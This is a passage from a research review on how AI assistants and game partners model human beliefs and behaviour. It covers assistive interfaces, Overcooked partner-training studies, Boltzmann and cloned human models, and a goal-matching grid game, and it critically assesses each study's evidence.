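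One of the four tasks includes a comparison that the 2018 study lacked. People had to navigate a 5 × 5 grid without seeing where they were. At each step, a message named one object in front of them, and the screen marked that object's known locations on a map. The researchers had deliberately left some objects off the map. One version of the assistant assumed that users knew every object's location, so it often named objects that stood in only one place but were missing from the map. These did not help users work out where they were. The other version estimated from users' moves whether they knew where the missing objects were. It inferred that they did not and switched to unique objects that were on the map.

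People reached the goal faster with the second version than with no assistance (F(1,11) = 18.02, p < .01). They rated the helpfulness of its guidance at 6.92 out of 7, compared with 6.00 for no assistance and 5.50 for the first version, which assumed they had a full map. They also made better progress with the second version than with the first, but the paper reports a significance test only for the comparison with no assistance.

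This is evidence from real users that an assistant can be useless when it wrongly assumes they know something. Users always played with the second version last, because it had to learn from the earlier games, so practice may have helped them. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since performance was fairly flat until that version began and then improved sharply. A bigger limitation is that the researchers created the gap in users' knowledge, and the software only had to estimate a single number that described exactly that gap.

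Another task used Lunar Lander, but the craft's body blended into the background, so players relied on a tilt indicator. The software inferred from players' inputs that they underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the indicator by an amount fitted to each person. If someone perceives half the tilt on the display, showing 20 degrees when the real tilt is 10 should lead her to perceive the true tilt. The craft's average tilt fell with the exaggerated indicator (F(1,11) = 6.30, p < .05), but every participant played that condition second.

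Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether more accurate beliefs caused these gains. An exaggerated indicator could prompt even a player who already perceived the tilt accurately to correct it sooner.

A third task was a driving game in which the picture was sometimes delayed. Without assistance, drivers agreed almost completely (6.83 out of 7) that they could tell this was happening. Yet they steered as if the picture were always current, so the software's model, in which drivers believe the picture is current, described their steering well. Replacing the delayed pictures with predictions of the present scene improved their driving considerably (F(1,11) = 41.01, p < .001). An assistant can therefore help by modelling a belief that the user doesn't hold, provided that the user acts as if they held it.

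### Users who learn

The 2018 method assumes that a player's beliefs stay the same, so its corrections can become wrong once she learns. Suppose she thinks that firing a thruster for one second adds 1 metre per second, when it really adds 2. The software halves her inputs, so a one-second press adds the 1 metre per second she expects. She has little opportunity to learn the truth while the assistance is on, because the craft behaves as she expects. If she practises without assistance and learns it, she will press for half a second to gain 1 metre per second. Software that still corrects for her old belief will halve that too, and she will gain only 0.5.

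In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) built a robot that teaches users instead. They recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with finger gestures, then trained a neural network to predict how a user's beliefs about the arm change with each movement the user sees. The robot uses these predictions to choose movements that should bring the user's beliefs closer to the truth, with a penalty for overriding the user.

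In the live test, ten other people guided the arm around four points on a table. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift in one direction. Half of each movement came from the user and half from the robot, which at first exaggerated the drift so that the user would notice it sooner. Each person also steered without this teaching, with the arm drifting in a different direction, and the order of the two conditions varied. With teaching, people's inputs were closer to the best ones for the arm's real behaviour (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). They noticed no improvement in their control or their understanding of the arm, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute.

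The improved inputs may not reflect better understanding, because the researchers measured them while the robot was still contributing half of every movement, and people may have been reacting to where it took the arm. Measuring their steering after the teaching stopped would show whether they had learned anything lasting. With real users, the researchers again compared the teaching only with no help. Tian and colleagues also treat people as noisily optimal given their current beliefs. They warn that if someone has another bias, such as short-sighted planning, the network will compensate by learning the wrong beliefs, and the robot could then influence the person in unintended ways.

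More recent work extends the approach from beliefs about physics to beliefs about the agent itself. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) studied people teaching an agent whose knowledge they might misjudge. The agent modelled how its teacher's mistaken beliefs about it developed and gave feedback to correct them. In an in-person study, this led people to give significantly more informative lessons.

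In *MindHelper* (2026), robots must notice when someone is wrong about where an object is and decide whether to step in. In one scenario, David is mistaken about where an apple is. The robot leaves him alone until the mistake stops him from finding it, then takes the apple out of the refrigerator and hands it to him.

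## Overcooked: partners trained with and without a model of human play

In most of the experiments so far, a machine helped a person with something they were already doing. In Overcooked, a cooperative video game about running a kitchen, the person and the program are equal partners, each controlling a cook. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the game for what became the best-known test of whether modelling people makes a program a better partner. Both players know the goal is to serve as many soups as possible, so the program doesn't have to work out what its partner wants and needs a human model only to predict what the partner will do.

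### Why a wrong assumption costs more in a team

Programs trained by playing other programs, often earlier versions of themselves, have done very well against human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to show why the same training may not produce a good teammate. In each tree, the program chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right.

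The first tree is a contest in which the person tries to keep the program's score down. The program goes right because 3 points is the most it can count on against a perfect opponent. If the person makes a mistake, the program scores 7, which is 4 more than it planned for.

In the second tree, the program and the person share a score. The program goes left because a perfect partner would then make the move worth 8. If the person makes the other move, the pair scores 1, the worst result in the tree.

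A program that plans for a perfect opponent expects the worst reply, so the opponent's mistakes can't leave it worse off than expected and may leave it better off. If it plans for a perfect partner instead, it expects the best reply, and the partner's mistakes can only hurt the pair or make no difference. In the second tree, going left is worth 7.3 points on average if the person has a one in ten chance of making the wrong move, but only 4.5 if the chance is one in two.

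Teams can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, give the example of two players who meet head-on and can pass each other on either side. A program that has only played with copies of itself may always choose the same side, so it collides with a person who chooses the other.

### The kitchen and the recordings

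To make a soup in any of the five kitchens, the players put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps for it to cook. One of them then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to a serving point, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share a small space and easily collide. |
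| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs. |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to get round a narrow loop without blocking each other. |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone. |
| Counter Circuit | The best plan, which is not obvious, is to pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them round. |

Carroll and colleagues describe a situation in which one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The person stands near the soup and a supply of dishes. The fastest plan is for the person to fill the pot while the program serves the soup, but most people would probably reach for a dish. A program that assumes a perfect partner expects the person to fetch an onion, so it goes for a dish too, and nobody fills the pot.

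To build a more realistic human model, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing online. They discarded incomplete games and those in which the pair scored below roughly what one person could score alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. For each layout, they used some of the games to build a clone for training an agent and the rest to build a second clone, the human proxy, for testing the agent.

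Because there were so few recordings, the researchers gave the clones a simplified view of the kitchen, made up of 64 hand-picked features such as the position of the nearest onion. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made any clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

The agent then learned to play with the first clone by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error to favour actions that lead to reward. Agents that started with a competent clone left it to do the work and never learned to play well themselves, except in Forced Coordination, where an agent that does nothing scores nothing. In the other layouts, the researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

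The clone-trained agent had two main rivals. One trained only in self-play. The other came from population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and the software repeatedly replaced the weakest with a copy of the best that had slightly altered training settings. Both rivals did very well with their training partners but much worse with the human proxy. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy than either rival did.

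### Sixty people and three agents

For the live study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person played all five layouts with one of the three agents. The agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). People scored more with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-trained agent (p < .01). Scores were highest with the clone-trained agent in three layouts, and in the other two they were about the same as with the better of the other two agents. In some cases, people scored significantly more with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people scored together.

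The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. The 224 degrees of freedom mean the test treated each game as a separate observation, although each person played several. The researchers also excluded 41 games. In many of these, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, F fell to 4.10, and the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). The paper gives p < .01 for the overall effect in that analysis, but an F of 4.10 with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about .02.

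The agents' behaviour fits the explanation that the rivals played as if their partners were like themselves. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait there for a soup while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, both rivals usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and, when carrying onions, tended to adapt to the person's route.

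The clone-trained agent's advantage over its rivals was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the rivals' inflexibility. In Cramped Room, for example, the rivals always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The proxy could not learn, so it kept colliding with them. People's learning would have helped the rivals more than the clone-trained agent, which needed less adjustment from its partner.

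A later experiment gives this explanation only partial support. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) analysed 23 people who each played 20 games with a self-play agent in Cramped Room. People changed their behaviour, gradually taking over more deliveries, but the pair's score stayed flat. Pairs of people improved steadily over the same number of games. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid any improvement in the person's play.

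There are two other reasons to expect a smaller advantage with people. Both clones came from the same pool of recordings, so the training clone was probably a better model of the proxy than of a new person. The researchers also improved the agents' training settings after the live study but updated only the simulated results, so people and the proxy did not play with exactly the same agents.

How much an agent gains from a human model also depends on how it uses the model. In two layouts, Carroll and colleagues tested a planner, a program that searches ahead for the best sequence of actions. The planner did well with the proxy when its human model was an exact copy of that proxy, but when its model was the other clone, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

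To keep the search manageable, the researchers made the planner treat the clone's most likely action as certain, and the proxy always took its most likely action. The planner might wait because it predicts that its partner will step aside. If the partner waits too, nothing in the kitchen changes, and the planner makes the same prediction again. An agent that allowed for several possible responses from its partner would have a reason to try something else.

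None of these comparisons tested the noisy-rational model. The self-play and population-trained agents acted as if their partners would behave like those they had trained with, and a second planner assumed its partner would follow the best joint plan. A Boltzmann model with a moderate β would have given some probability to the partner choosing the bottom pot or going the other way round the ring. However, tests of Boltzmann-based partners in Overcooked have relied on recorded human behaviour.

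### Human data or varied partners?

The clone-trained agent may have done better simply because a clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so the agent encountered more situations in training. If so, recordings of people are unnecessary, and any sufficiently varied set of partners would work.

Carroll and colleagues raised this objection but thought it was probably wrong. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but the agent trained this way had the same problems as the self-play agent. Planners can compute what to do from any position, but the one that assumed a perfect partner still did badly with the proxy.

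Neither reply is strong. The population had only three agents, all with the same type of network, and agents that train together on a shared task tend to end up playing alike. The planner had an action for every position, so it could recover when its partner did something unexpected, but it wasn't ready for every partner because it kept planning as if its partner would play perfectly.

Strouse and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, tested the objection using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because these agents never trained together, they could settle on different habits, such as which side to pass on. The researchers saved each agent at three stages: before any training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. This produced 96 partners, from beginners to experts.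 They then trained a new agent with partners drawn from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

Agents did much better when they had trained with partners from all three stages than when they had trained only with the experts. They delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game rather than 4.7 when paired with a cloned human proxy, and 8.6 rather than 1.0 when paired with untrained partners. Varying the size and type of the training partners' networks helped when the pool contained only experts, but added nothing when it already included the earlier stages.

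The pool partly resembles a range of noisy-rational partners. An untrained agent acts almost at random, as if β were near 0, and an expert acts as if β were high. The half-trained agents fit less well because they probably have bad habits, and the separately trained experts differ in habits as well as skill. Fictitious Co-Play therefore exposes an agent to some systematic differences that changing β alone would not produce.

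In the live study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents from any other training method (every p < 0.001), including one trained with a human clone. They also preferred it to all the others (every p < 0.05). It moved more than the other agents, probably because it was better at getting around its partner. People stood still much of the time, which an agent trained only with experts would rarely have seen.

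The study also supports part of the 2019 result, since the clone-trained agent again outscored the self-play agent (p < 0.001). However, the clone-trained agent did not deliver significantly more soups than an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together. People still preferred the clone-trained agent (p = 0.003), so human data may have made it a more pleasant partner without raising the score.

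This is good evidence that a useful partner can be trained without recordings of people, but weaker evidence that varied partners are better than human data. Strouse and colleagues trained their clone on half of five games per layout, about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues had used, although they report that their results were comparable overall. The clone-trained agent also trained with only one simulated person, while its rival trained with 96 partners. A fairer test would give one agent a large pool of different human clones and the other an equally large pool of self-play agents. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and cite a study in which agents that trained with several clones worked better with unfamiliar programs.

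### Live studies from 2026

Four studies from 2026 tested newer agents with real people. None of their live comparisons included an agent trained on recordings of people, so they can't settle the dispute. They tested what else might make a partner useful, starting with whether predicting the person's actions helps.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Co-π-tree, a method in which GPT-4o writes the agent's strategy as readable if-then rules. Some rules predict the partner's next action, for example that a partner who has just picked up an onion will probably put it in a pot. Other rules use that prediction to choose the agent's own action. If the partner seems about to deliver a soup, the agent can start on the next one.

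The experiment compared this agent with two weaker versions. One had prediction rules written by GPT-4o but didn't use the predictions to choose its actions, and the other had no prediction rules. Twenty volunteers, nearly all new to the game, took part. The full version had the highest average score in all five layouts and the version without prediction rules had the lowest, though some of the differences were not significant. The volunteers were spread across the layouts, so the groups may have been small.

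With AI partners, however, the version that did not use its predictions beat the full version in six of the ten combinations of layout and starting role. The researchers suggest that AI partners are harder to interpret, so predictions about them are less reliable. If so, tests with simulated partners can undervalue a human model that helps with real people.

This is the closest of the four to a direct live test of modelling a partner, because the versions differed mainly in how they used predictions. The human model came from a language model's general knowledge rather than a Boltzmann formula or a clone of recorded players.

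In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) looked for a better way to learn from varied partners. Their agent, PASD, has up to six skills, each a pattern of behaviour that lasts several steps. One part of the agent chooses a skill and another carries it out. During training, the agent earns extra reward when a skill leads to similar situations with different partners and those situations differ from the ones other skills produce. This should stop the skills from all turning into the same behaviour.

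The researchers recruited 25 people online and used results from the 19 who completed both sessions. Participants played one session with PASD and one with HiPT, an earlier agent that also uses skills. The average score was higher with PASD in every layout. In Cramped Room, for example, it was 118 with PASD and 80 with HiPT, and in Forced Coordination it was 35 with PASD and 20 with HiPT. The paper reports no significance tests for these differences.

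The tests with people also left out a stronger rival than HiPT. Fictitious Co-Play beat HiPT in all five layouts when the researchers tested them with a cloned proxy, though PASD beat both. It's also unclear how much of the gain with people came from adapting to them. In four of the layouts, the agent lost 20 points in training whenever its partner delivered a soup, which cancels the reward for that delivery. This would encourage an agent to do the deliveries itself, and a fast agent can raise a beginner's score that way without adapting much.

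Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their clone, unlike people, could not learn during a game. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) addressed this limitation in *NestRL*. They used a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both players. The players can't talk, so they have to settle on the same recipe by watching each other.

The researchers first train a group of partners to adapt to simple programs with fixed strategies. These partners learn to wait until they can see which recipe the other player is making. The researchers then freeze them and train the final agent to play with them. Since its partners tend to wait, the final agent learns to start on a recipe early, and the partners usually follow.

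Twenty-five people played two rounds of five games with this agent and two such rounds with PACE, an earlier agent that learns to identify what kind of partner it has. They completed a dish in 79.6 per cent of games with the new agent and 52.0 per cent with PACE (t(24) = 2.41, p = .024). The success rate rose over a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE, and the two trends differed significantly (p = .008). People also rated the new agent more adaptive.

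The rating is surprising because in simulations the new agent usually led and its partner followed. Committing early resembles the stubbornness that caused collisions in 2019, but here it gave people something clear to adapt to. People also lost no reward by following, because all three recipes earned the same amount. If someone privately preferred one recipe, an agent that always led could complete more dishes and still give that person less of what they wanted. Biswas and colleagues leave such hidden preferences to future work.

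The largest of the four live studies varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues had proposed training one agent to work in any layout, because such an agent could not rely on habits that suit a single kitchen and might learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with Fictitious Co-Play in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a group of self-play agents in many computer-generated kitchens and saved each at an early, middle and late stage. They then trained a new agent, CECP, in similarly varied kitchens with the saved agents as partners. CECP also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires some ability to predict its partner.

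Seventy-three people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP's average score was significantly higher than that of every other agent. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had never trained in either layout, whereas Fictitious Co-Play and three other agents had trained specifically for them.

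The remaining rival had trained in varied kitchens but only with itself. CECP's lead over it suggests that varied partners still help when the kitchens vary. A simpler simulated game, in which two players had to meet at one of two places, supports this. The self-play agent coped well with new locations but did worse with new partners. However, CECP also learned to predict the next state of the kitchen, and the rival did not. Removing that prediction lowered CECP's scores in tests with AI partners, so we can't tell from the live result how much of the lead came from varied partners.

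CECP also formed a rough estimate of its partner's skill. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the agent's internal activity whether an AI partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, then applied it to games with people. The people it classed as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the classes matched experience only loosely. In one situation with AI partners, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, and left the last one for the partner to add. With a less skilled partner, it tended to take the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking. An agent can therefore learn a limited human model from simulated partners alone, at least of traits like skill, which half-trained programs can imitate.

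## Boltzmann and learned models tested on recorded human behaviour

In 2022, Laidlaw and Dragan trained Overcooked partners on the assumption that the other player is noisy-rational, but tested them only with models trained to imitate players recorded by Carroll and colleagues. They also proposed the Boltzmann policy distribution, a modified noisy-rational model that can learn from errors a person repeats.

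### Habits instead of fresh errors

As in the earlier example of the walk to work, repeated errors don't change the ordinary model's predictions once the goal is known. If the model gives a player carrying onions a 20 per cent chance of taking the long way round the counter, it gives the same chance on the tenth trip, even if the player has gone the long way every time.

The Boltzmann policy distribution applies the same exponential formula to whole ways of playing. A policy π is a rule that gives a probability for every action in every situation, and the model's probability for a policy is

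P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the average total score from following the policy, with later points discounted. Better policies are more likely, but players keep the policy they start with, so their errors persist and each action is evidence about what they will do later.

In a simplified version of the counter example, 12 per cent of players habitually go the long way, 88 per cent habitually go the short way, and everyone follows their habit nine times in ten. The chance of a long first trip is again about 20 per cent. Bayes' rule raises the predicted chance that the next trip is long to 54 per cent after one long trip, 83 per cent after two, and 89 per cent after three.

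A real policy covers far more situations than this, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. Its inputs are the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. Training favours policies that score well and differ from one another. The researchers then drew 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far.

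Laidlaw and Dragan's model doesn't require recordings of people, but it does require knowing what they want. In Overcooked, everyone wants to serve soup. The problem would be harder for a robot arm that didn't know the user's goal, because a long detour could reflect a habit or a different goal. They expect their model to help infer goals too, but left that to future work.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, suggests a simpler change, letting β vary with the situation. The model could then predict more errors in a narrow corridor than in an open room. However, a low β means only that errors are common in that situation, not that they go in a particular direction, so one long trip round the counter would still not help the model predict the next. Lerner planned to compare this model with the other two on recorded Overcooked play but did not run the experiment. The only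 result is from a small simulated grid, where the method recovered the settings of an artificial agent that followed the method's assumptions.

### Predictions in three kitchens

Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well each model predicted people's actions in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. They used cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower scores are better. A model that gives the game's six actions equal probability scores ln 6, or 1.79.

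Neither the ordinary Boltzmann model nor a self-play agent did better than random guessing in any of the three layouts. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other recordings from the same layout.

The ordinary model's result depends partly on the choice of β. The researchers set β at 10 for both Boltzmann models because lower values produced simulated players who scored almost nothing. Fitting β to the recordings would have ensured that the model predicted them at least as well as random guessing, since β = 0 is random guessing. But people in the recordings served plenty of soup, which players with a very low β would not, so a single β apparently can't match both how people move and how well they cook.

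Much of the ordinary model's error came from steps in which people waited. The game ran at nearly seven steps a second, and people did nothing in more than half of them, but a noisy-rational player with β = 10 rarely has a reason to stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these steps, the ordinary model predicted better, although the clone and the policy distribution were still more accurate. Part of its error was therefore due to people's speed rather than their strategy, and an extra parameter for how often people pause might have corrected that part.

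Counting the steps where players waited also made weak models look accurate. One predictor assumed that players followed random policies and had no information about the goal. It seemed to rival the clone until the researchers removed the waiting steps. On the remaining steps, the policy distribution predicted the correct action slightly less often than the clone did.

Better evidence for persistent habits comes from cases where a player returned to the same position several times in one game and made the same poor move each time. Laidlaw and Dragan show one such case from each kitchen. Their model came to predict the poor move, while the ordinary model kept predicting a better one.

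### Partners for a human proxy

The researchers also trained a partner with each human model and paired it with a human proxy. Partners trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model tended to score poorly. Those trained with the policy distribution scored higher in all three layouts and came close to the score of the partner trained with a clone.

It is less clear that they did better by adapting to individual habits. Partners that could remember the player's earlier actions scored about the same as those that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train. Another possibility is that the benefit came from practising with many different players, as in Fictitious Co-Play, rather than from recognising any one player's habits.

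As in the 2019 tests, the proxy favoured the clone-trained partner and couldn't learn to work around an inflexible one. The Boltzmann partners' poor scores are a reason to doubt that they would help real people, but a live test might therefore have shown a smaller gap.

For each layout, the clone learned from roughly half of the recorded games, less than half an hour of play by pairs of people. The policy distribution used no recordings beforehand and adapted to a player within a single game. Avoiding half an hour of recording matters little for one kitchen in a browser game, but it would matter much more for a household robot if every new home needed its own recordings.

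### When recordings are scarce

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) tested how well a single clone works across many kitchens. They trained it on 32,000 steps of play from 40 kitchens, out of about 10^13 possible ones, and tested it in five others. The clone received a full description of each kitchen instead of the hand-picked features that had helped the 2019 clones learn from little data.

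When paired with a copy of itself, the plain clone delivered no soup in any of the five test kitchens. Partners trained with it scored lower than self-play agents, the reverse of the 2019 result. A poor enough learned model can therefore be worse than assuming that people play perfectly.

To address this, the researchers started with a self-play agent that could already cook in many kitchens and trained it to imitate the recordings, so it had to learn from them only how people differ from expert players. Partners trained with these models scored highest in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by small margins.

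The human players in this study were simulated. Each was a planner that chose the next useful task but waited in half of all steps. This suits the proposed solution unusually well, because such a player is close to an expert who often pauses. Yang and colleagues report similar preliminary results with two other simulated players, which also made random slips. Neither persistently misunderstood the game, which would have made the test harder.

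Swamy and colleagues also used only simulated people, in a driving task. A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A person is driving behind the robot. The robot does best by moving into the left lane ahead of the person, who should slow down to make room.

One version of the robot used a theory-of-mind model, which assumes that drivers pursue known aims, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learns only how much weight they give to each. It predicts the driver's best plan, so it is the noisy-rational model without the noise. The other used a neural network that made no assumptions about the driver's aims. Both models first learned from examples of a person driving alone.

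With the theory-of-mind model, the robot merged in front of the person from the start, because the model included the assumption that drivers try not to hit other cars. The neural network's training data had no examples of a driver giving way, so the robot let the person pass. Practice did not help, because the robot never attempted the merge and so never collected an example of someone making room for it. The network matched the theory-of-mind model only when the researchers added data from a robot that already had the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

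In that comparison the simulated driver fitted the theory exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways. For example, one version had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, and a third braked in a panic when another car came up close behind. The theory-of-mind model still did better with little data, and the neural network caught up in most cases. When they trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the theory-of-mind model usually did better.

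These results show that a partly wrong theory can still be useful, but not how wrong the theory is about real drivers, because the researchers chose the errors. Swamy and colleagues expect that a neural network with enough suitable data would usually outperform the theory.

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, describe the same trade-off in predicting how drivers move. Learned predictors capture subtle behaviour but become unreliable in unusual situations, while predictors that assume drivers plan are cruder but more consistent. They suggest using the learned predictor by default and switching to the planning-based one when a situation looks unfamiliar. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations proved unreliable, but a simple classifier trained to spot faults in the predicted paths worked surprisingly well.

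Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, model behaviour using routines instead of goals. A language model takes someone's recent actions and writes many short programs that could have produced them, such as one for patrolling a route. The method then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that best match the actions, with a small allowance for slips. Like a policy in Laidlaw and Dragan's model, a program can represent a persistent habit.

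This method predicted the actions of people recorded playing a grid game about as well as human observers did, and more accurately than a behaviour-cloning network or a method that infers goals and beliefs. Much of the paper's other evidence comes from artificial agents that followed hand-written programs, which favours a method that searches for programs. The human recordings provide a fairer test, but it measured only prediction, not whether an assistant using the method would help anyone.

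### Goals inferred from words and actions

Noisy-rational models can be much more accurate when they also use what a person says. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* with a puzzle in which a player wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and an assistant can fetch keys and open doors. If the player asks for a red key and there are three, the assistant has to work out which one the player means.

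Their software assumes the player makes a noisy-rational plan for both of them and then mentions part of it. For each possible goal, it calculates how well the player's movements fit such a plan. A language model estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to use the player's words. The software treats β as uncertain rather than fixed.

The researchers also showed the puzzles to 100 people, who judged which gem the player wanted and how the assistant should help. The software's inferences about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgments, and its choices of help had a correlation of 0.96. For a version that used only the player's movements, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.45. That version gave the right gem an average probability of 0.31, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The version that used both words and movements gave it 0.74, and the human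 judges gave it 0.67.

The result from movements alone was poor partly because the researchers designed the puzzles to vary how much the movements and the words each revealed. But it still shows how much an assistant can lose by ignoring what people say.

The human judges only observed the player, whose moves and requests the researchers had written. The close agreement is therefore evidence that the noisy-rational model resembles how people interpret one another, but it doesn't show that the model resembles how people act. If a player had the controls backwards, human observers might well infer the wrong goal too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the benefit of the help only with a simulated player, and they did not compare their software with a model trained on recordings of people.

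### Why the best predictor may not make the best partner

In the study by Yang and colleagues, the plain clone had the best (lowest) cross-entropy in the test kitchens, at 1.60, compared with 1.70 and 1.61 for the two models that started from a self-play agent. However, the plain clone never served a soup, and it scored well largely because it gave waiting too high a probability.

A much simpler rule would have scored even better. If players wait in half of all steps, a rule that always gives waiting a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five actions 0.1 has a cross-entropy of about 1.50. The rule ignores what is happening in the kitchen, so it would be useless for training a partner. Cross-entropy counts every step equally, but a partner's success may depend on a few of them, such as when two cooks meet in a corridor.

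Even at those moments, a better prediction matters only if it changes what the partner does. Suppose a robot should give way at a door whenever it predicts more than a 30 per cent chance that someone is about to come through. If someone is coming, raising the predicted chance from 50 to 90 per cent makes the prediction much better, but the robot would have given way anyway. Lowering it from 31 to 29 per cent barely affects the score, but the robot no longer gives way and the two collide.

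A human model used for training also has to behave plausibly over a whole task. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models using 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses in Minecraft from a visible plan. The table shows four of them. The first model was trained by reinforcement learning to approximate a noisy-rational builder, and the second was a stronger planner.

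| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Stronger planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The game has over 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. Giving every action the same probability would score about 9.9, so the approximately noisy-rational model did worse than random guessing. It assigned high probability to efficient building, but real builders often did something else.

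The clone predicted people best but built only about half as much as they did, because its small errors added up and led it into situations unlike those in the recordings. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to that of real people. The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The models that combined cloning with planning seemed to produce the best assistants.

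*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes a similar improvement to human proxies for the card game Hanabi. The proxies started as clones and were then trained by reinforcement learning, with a constraint that kept their play human-like. They predicted people's moves about as well as the original clones but played much better with copies of themselves.

A poor prediction can even improve the result. One of Swamy and colleagues' simulated drivers was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front, which earned more reward over the whole drive. An accurate prediction would have made the robot wait, because it could plan only a short way ahead. In an earlier version of the task, the robot approached from behind and its goal was to get the person to move over. Almost any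 prediction, even a random one, led to the right plan.

The clone behind the most successful agent in the 2019 live study also predicted the participants' actions much less accurately than the proxy's.

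## A goal-matching game in which people read the AI's intentions

A clone trained on recordings can predict a player's next move, but it usually doesn't model what that player thinks the partner is trying to do. In real teamwork, people watch where a partner is heading and adjust their own plans. Yu and colleagues tested whether an AI that models this behavior makes a better partner. Their three main experiments involved 890 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

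The game takes place on an eight-by-eight grid. The person can reach one star and one triangle, and the AI can reach another star and another triangle. At each step, both players simultaneously move up, down, left or right, or stay where they are. They score if they reach the same shape within 20 moves and get nothing if they reach different shapes or collide. They can see each other but can't otherwise communicate. Since neither player can score alone, the experiments can compare different partners but can't compare playing with a partner to playing alone.

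### Why it matters whether the person is watching

In an example from Yu and colleagues, a person and an AI have to put out a fire. They need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher, and each can fetch one. Suppose the hydrant is 2 steps from the person and 3 from the AI, while the extinguisher is 4 steps from the person and 8 from the AI.

An AI that expects the person to take the nearest tool will go for the extinguisher, and the pair will have both tools after 8 steps. If the person is watching, the AI can do better by heading for the hydrant. The person sees this and fetches the extinguisher, which is a longer walk for them, but the pair has both tools after about 4 steps. If the person isn't watching, both go to the hydrant, and the AI has to turn back for the extinguisher.

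The two models of the person in this example come from level-k reasoning, an economics framework that Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson set out in 1994. A level-0 player ignores what the other players are doing. A level-1 player assumes that the others are level-0 and plans accordingly. Yu and colleagues replace the standard level-0 player, which plays perfectly, with one that imitates real people and makes human mistakes.

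Their level-1 player infers the AI's goal with Bayes' rule:

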